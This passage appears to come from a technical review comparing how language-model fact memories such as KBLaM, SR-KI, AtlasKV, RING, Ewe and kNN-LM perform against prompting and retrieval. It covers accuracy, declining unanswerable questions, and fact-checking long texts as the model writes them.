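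### The same facts in the prompt and in a memory

Yu and colleagues, who built SR-KI, gave the same Qwen2.5-7B model 100 entries in three ways. The model had to state the fact and the random letter that labelled it. They then repeated the test with other names for the same people, things and relations.

| Where the entries were | Answer (BERTScore) | Right label | Answer, other names | Right label, other names |
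|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.99 | 67% | 0.58 | 57% |
| KBLaM | 0.87 | 97% | 0.63 | 89% |
| SR-KI | 0.85 | 98% | 0.71 | 94% |

The prompt was clearly better at preserving the wording of a fact. Its poor results on labels are harder to interpret because the two memories had been trained on 150,000 questions in this format, while the prompted model had only a few worked examples. Training the prompted model on the same questions would have made the comparison fair.

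The prompt's fall from 0.99 to 0.58 when the names changed may be less serious than it looks, because it may come mostly from refusals. The model had instructions to decline if the entries did not contain the answer, so it would decline when it failed to recognise a name. An empty answer seems to score about −1.27 on this scale, the value KBLaM repeatedly gets with stores too large for it. If 18% of the prompted answers were refusals with that score, and the rest were as good as before, the average would be 0.58. Yu and colleagues do not break the scores down like this, so the explanation is a guess.

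SR-KI's answers got worse as the store grew. BERTScore fell to 0.78 with 1,000 entries, 0.67 with 10,000 and 0.60 with 40,000. Search errors explain only part of the decline. With 40,000 entries, 96% of the needed ones were among the 100 that the model kept, yet it gave the right label only 69% of the time. When the whole store held just 100 entries, it gave the right label 98% of the time. The 100 best matches out of 40,000 resemble the question far more than 100 random entries do, so they are more likely to mislead the model. Requiring the later layers to use the same 100 entries helped. When each layer chose its own, the share of right labels fell to 36%.

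Yu and colleagues could not test prompts with more than 300 entries because their 40-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory. This limit came from their set-up, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced single facts almost perfectly from a list of 7,000 in Zahn and Chana's tests. With that many facts, a memory is cheaper than a prompt, but there is no evidence yet that it is more accurate.

In other comparisons, too, putting the facts in the prompt was more accurate when they fit. Huang and colleagues, who built AtlasKV, had GPT-4o grade answers from 0 to 1. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored over 0.9, well above both AtlasKV and KBLaM, but they could test this with no more than about 100 facts. Their sample answers show how the memories can lose details. One stored fact was that Morocco thinks synthetic biology "should be considered as a new and emerging issue". AtlasKV's answer described it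 as "a new frontier", and KBLaM's was a request for more context.

Wang and colleagues found that KBLaM did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt on invented facts like those it had trained on, but worse on facts from the Enron emails. One of the Enron facts was that Sitraka provides internet software technologies for IT organisations. KBLaM's answer was that it provides networking solutions for businesses, which a reader who did not know the company would have no reason to doubt.

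Moving facts out of the prompt does not by itself cause these losses. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a test in which a model received the same two paragraphs either as text or as keys and values it had computed earlier from that text. On 500 questions from HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 65.2% both ways, and none of its answers differed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% both ways on 200 questions. Without the paragraphs, Qwen scored 28.4% and Llama scored 29.5%.

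The match is expected, because a transformer that reads text in the prompt computes those same keys and values. But the scores dropped by about six points when the researchers left out the formatting that normally surrounds a system message. The saved vectors also take up as much space as a cached prompt. KBLaM, SR-KI and AtlasKV save space by compressing each value into a single vector, which probably causes much of the lost accuracy.

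### The missing comparison with retrieval

Most developers with 10,000 facts would use RAG rather than put them all in a prompt, so RAG is the most important baseline for a fact memory. None of the three studies above compares its answers with RAG's. Wang and colleagues compare KBLaM with RAG only on speed and memory use. Yu and colleagues compare SR-KI with ordinary search at finding the right entries, but they don't give those entries to a model and score its answers. Huang and colleagues claim that their method is more effective than RAG, but they compare the two only on the computing resources they use.

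The omission matters because ordinary search is good at this task. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested BM25, the word-matching formula, on KBLaM's own facts. It ranked the right fact first slightly more often than KBLaM did on the invented facts, and its lead was larger on the Enron emails. KBLaM did better only when the questions used different names from those in the store. A program that fetched the top five facts with BM25 and put them in the prompt would therefore have found the right fact about as often as KBLaM did, and the model could have copied the exact wording.

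Xu and colleagues do include RAG in their comparison. They conclude that KBLaM, SR-KI and AtlasKV all fall behind it at scale, which they attribute to fixed ways of searching the memory. Their own system, RING, learns how to search but has no separate store. It copies each feed-forward network in the model and trains only the copies on the new documents. A small router then selects either the original network or the copy for each token. When asked a question, the model first writes out a relevant passage of about three sentences from memory, then answers from it. It is trained to recite the right passage and give the right answer through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its output.

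The RING experiments used about 170,000 Chinese and English news articles, all published after the base model's training data ended, so that data could not have contained the answers. The paper reports that RING matched strong RAG systems in accuracy and ran 3 to 19 times as fast.

RING puts the facts back into weights, where an editor cannot correct them one by one. The recited passage looks like a quotation, but the model generates it, so it can contain errors that the original article did not. For someone choosing between a fact memory and RAG, the verdict on the fact memories is the more useful finding, though it comes from the designers of a competing system.

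### Declining when the store has no answer

A model that declines to answer when its store lacks a fact avoids a factual error. Wang and colleagues tested this behavior with sets of 100 questions, each including 20 with no answer in the store. They measured recall, the share of those 20 that the model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. A model that declined all 20 and also 20 of the 80 answerable questions would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

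As the store grew, recall for refusing unanswerable questions stayed level for both KBLaM and Llama with the facts in its prompt, so neither began inventing answers. Both increasingly refused questions they could have answered, so precision fell, and it fell faster for Llama. The comparison again gives KBLaM an advantage, because a tenth of its training consisted of unanswerable questions, while Llama had only an instruction to apologise if it found nothing.

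Yu and colleagues found the opposite problem. SR-KI and their retrained KBLaM were about equally good at declining to answer with 1,000 entries, but both increasingly failed to do so as the store grew. The questions may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues asked about names unrelated to the store, such as "Pesto Paladin". Yu and colleagues took their questions from Wikidata, and a larger store of Wikidata facts is more likely to have another fact about the same person, or the same relation for someone else.

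SR-KI's way of narrowing down the entries could make this worse. When a small store lacks the answer, the model's attention spreads over all the entries, which may help it detect that nothing fits. With a store of 40,000 entries, the model uses only the 100 best matches, and all of them may look relevant. The second round of training, which taught SR-KI to rank entries, also made it somewhat worse at declining to answer.

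Yu and colleagues consider this a minor drawback given the better answers, but that depends on how the model is used. A model that cannot decline will answer from the nearest wrong entry, as Ahn and colleagues' model did when it gave an actress's place of birth as her place of death. If a user asks for a drug's dosage, declining to answer is far better than giving a wrong dose.

### Checking a long text while the model writes it

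A long answer gives a model many chances to be wrong. If each claim is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a text with 55 claims has a 33% chance of containing no errors. The relevant facts also change from one paragraph to the next, so a single search at the start will miss some of them.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Ewe, a system built at Meta that keeps searching and checking facts as the model writes. Ewe first retrieves passages for the user's request. A frozen Llama 3.1 model reads each passage separately, and the program saves the passage's keys and values as one unit of the memory. The model then begins its answer, and from time to time the program pauses it after a complete sentence. The program uses the request and the new sentence to search for more passages, and a fact-checking model extracts the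 sentence's claims and compares them with Google results.

In one example, the model writes that the bird of paradise, a houseplant, prefers a dry atmosphere. According to a page the checker finds, the plant thrives in 60–70% humidity. The program adds this text to the memory, deletes the false sentence and has the model rewrite it. When the memory is full, new units replace the oldest ones.

Ewe's attention formula keeps the memory from outweighing the text. At each layer, the model computes attention once for each of the $k$ units, each time joined with the request and the answer so far, and once for the request and answer alone. It then averages the $k+1$ results, weighting each by the bottom of its softmax fraction. Let $S_i$ be the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the tokens of unit $i$, and $S_X$ the same sum over the request and answer. Because the request and answer take part in every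 one of the computations, their share of the attention is

$$\frac{(k+1)\,S_X}{\sum_i S_i + (k+1)\,S_X}$$

With ten units whose sums all equal $S_X$, this is 11/21, or 52%. If all the text shared one ordinary softmax, it would be 1/11, or 9%. KBLaM needs a separate correction for the same purpose.

Chen and colleagues tested Ewe with four sets of requests for detailed, factual answers. The table gives VeriScore for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In "self-checking", the model questions its own draft and revises it without an outside source.

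| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Self-checking | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Retrieval at the start | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

The abstract gives the improvement as 2 to 6 points, which roughly matches Ewe's lead of 0.9 to 5.9 points over plain retrieval. Ewe gains 3.1 to 12.6 points over the model alone, and plain retrieval accounts for more than half of that gain on all four datasets. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Ewe's lead over retrieval shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model is less able to use a correction.

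Self-checking scored poorly partly because it shortened the answers, which left them with few errors but too few claims to score well on this measure. GPT-4o judged Ewe's answers to be as helpful as the plain model's, preferring them about half the time. It preferred the answers from plain retrieval only 37% to 49% of the time.

Ewe checks its sentences with the same models that VeriScore later uses to grade them, so a claim that the checker wrongly accepts will also get credit in the final score. To test for this problem, six people judged whether sentences from the answers were factual. Their agreement with VeriScore, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for Ewe and 0.61 for plain retrieval, so Ewe had not made the measure less reliable. But this comparison rests on only 95 usable judgements, and it does not show how many true sentences each system wrote. Ewe also had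 access to Google while plain retrieval did not, so some of its lead may come from the better source.

### Which parts of Ewe matter

Most of Chen and colleagues' further experiments used 50 requests per set, so small differences mean little. Changing the collection that Ewe searched had the largest effect. On LongFact, Ewe scored 67.9 with Wikipedia alone and 74.8 with Wikipedia plus C4, a large collection of web pages. That 7-point gap is twice Ewe's lead over plain retrieval on the full set. On AlpacaFact, however, Ewe did better with Wikipedia alone.

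Passages with the right information worked better as corrections than instructions to avoid a false claim. After such an instruction, the model sometimes repeated the false claim with a note that it might not be accurate. Deleting a false sentence and having the model try again without any evidence still raised the score slightly.

Too many units in the memory lowered the share of true claims, probably because old passages stayed there after the text had moved on. Short units made the answers more precise, while long ones, which combine several passages, led to more supported claims but also more errors. More frequent fact-checking always helped, but each check requires a search and two model calls. Chen and colleagues got better results with fewer checks by checking only when the model's own probabilities indicated uncertainty.

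### Better predictions without better texts

Many studies of memories report perplexity. kNN-LM, which stores contexts and the words that follow them, lowers it considerably. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tested whether kNN-LM also improves the text a model writes. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe, used a small GPT-2 model with a store of 117 million entries from Wikipedia articles. The store lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They then had the model continue 5,000 passages with and without the store.

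The continuations were no better with the store. Overlap with the names in the real article, a rough sign of factual accuracy, went from 0.14 to 0.13. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs and preferred the version without the store 51% of the time. Both versions contained absurd errors. Without the store, the model wrote that a man born in 1584 was alive in 1742. With it, the model wrote that a northbound highway curved both northeast and northwest. A related system, trained from the start to use its store, also showed no improvement.

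One reason is that the store improved the prediction of only 42% of words and made the rest slightly worse. Average perplexity can still fall, because the gains are much larger than the losses. The store had a weight of 0.25 in these tests, so when it does not offer the right word, that word's probability drops by a quarter, which lowers its log probability by $\ln(1/0.75) \approx 0.29$. When the model alone gives the right word 1% and the store is certain of it, the probability rises to about 26%, which raises the log probability by 3.25, enough to make up for 11 of those losses. For someone reading a finished text, that gain does not cancel the losses, because each of the 11 worse predictions can send a sentence in the wrong direction, and even where the store helped, the model will pick a different word three times out of four.

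The other reason is that the search compares the store with text the model has just written. As that text drifts away from anything in the store, the matches become less useful. The store's predictions also became uncertain faster than the model's own. Perplexity tests don't reveal this problem because every prediction starts from genuine text.

Geng, Zhao and Rush also found in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) that kNN-LM did well on tasks that mostly required recall but struggled with questions that required combining several pieces of information, even when the researchers made sure that it retrieved the right entries. This fits its design, because no layer of the model can process the retrieved entries.

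These results are evidence against kNN-LM's method of mixing probabilities for every word, more than against memories in general. A model such as Co-LMLM searches only where it predicts a fact and can process what it retrieves, and it improves answers as well as perplexity. But when a study reports only perplexity, there is little reason to assume that the model's texts contain fewer errors.

### Errors that a perfect store would leave

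Even if every entry were true and the search never failed, some errors would remain, most obviously about facts the store does not have. Huang and colleagues asked AtlasKV the same questions with two stores. With 100 facts that did not include the answers, it scored 11 and 14 out of 100 on two datasets. With 10,000 facts that did include them, it scored 46 and 51. The gain from better coverage far outweighed the harm from the extra distractors, though the scores were still only about half the maximum.

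A model can also draw a wrong conclusion from the right facts. For example, it might read that Darwin was born in 1809 and died in 1882, then write that he lived to 83. In the *Knowledge Packs* tests, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 79% of the questions that compare two things, but only 60% of those that require identifying one thing to look up another. Part of that gap may come from the search, which fetched only two of ten paragraphs. In Zahn and Chana's test, the prompt contained all the facts, so search can't explain why the model answered only 6 of 19 such questions correctly.

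Models also add to the facts they receive. Crespin and colleagues found that a model with retrieved passages in its prompt can ignore them or state things they do not contain. In one of KBLaM's sample answers, the store recorded only that something called Tidal Surge aims "to generate clean and sustainable energy". When asked how, KBLaM answered that it harnesses tidal currents, and so did Llama with the fact in its prompt. Both must have got this detail from the name.

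Finally, a store cannot help with a fact that the model never looks up. This caused 12 of the 45 wrong answers that Feldman and colleagues examined. Long texts create many more chances for it to happen, since a model may not treat a passing remark as a factual claim. A system like Ewe can catch some of these errors afterwards, because its checker examines the finished sentence whether or not the model was uncertain. It will still miss claims that the checker fails to extract or for which a web search finds nothing.
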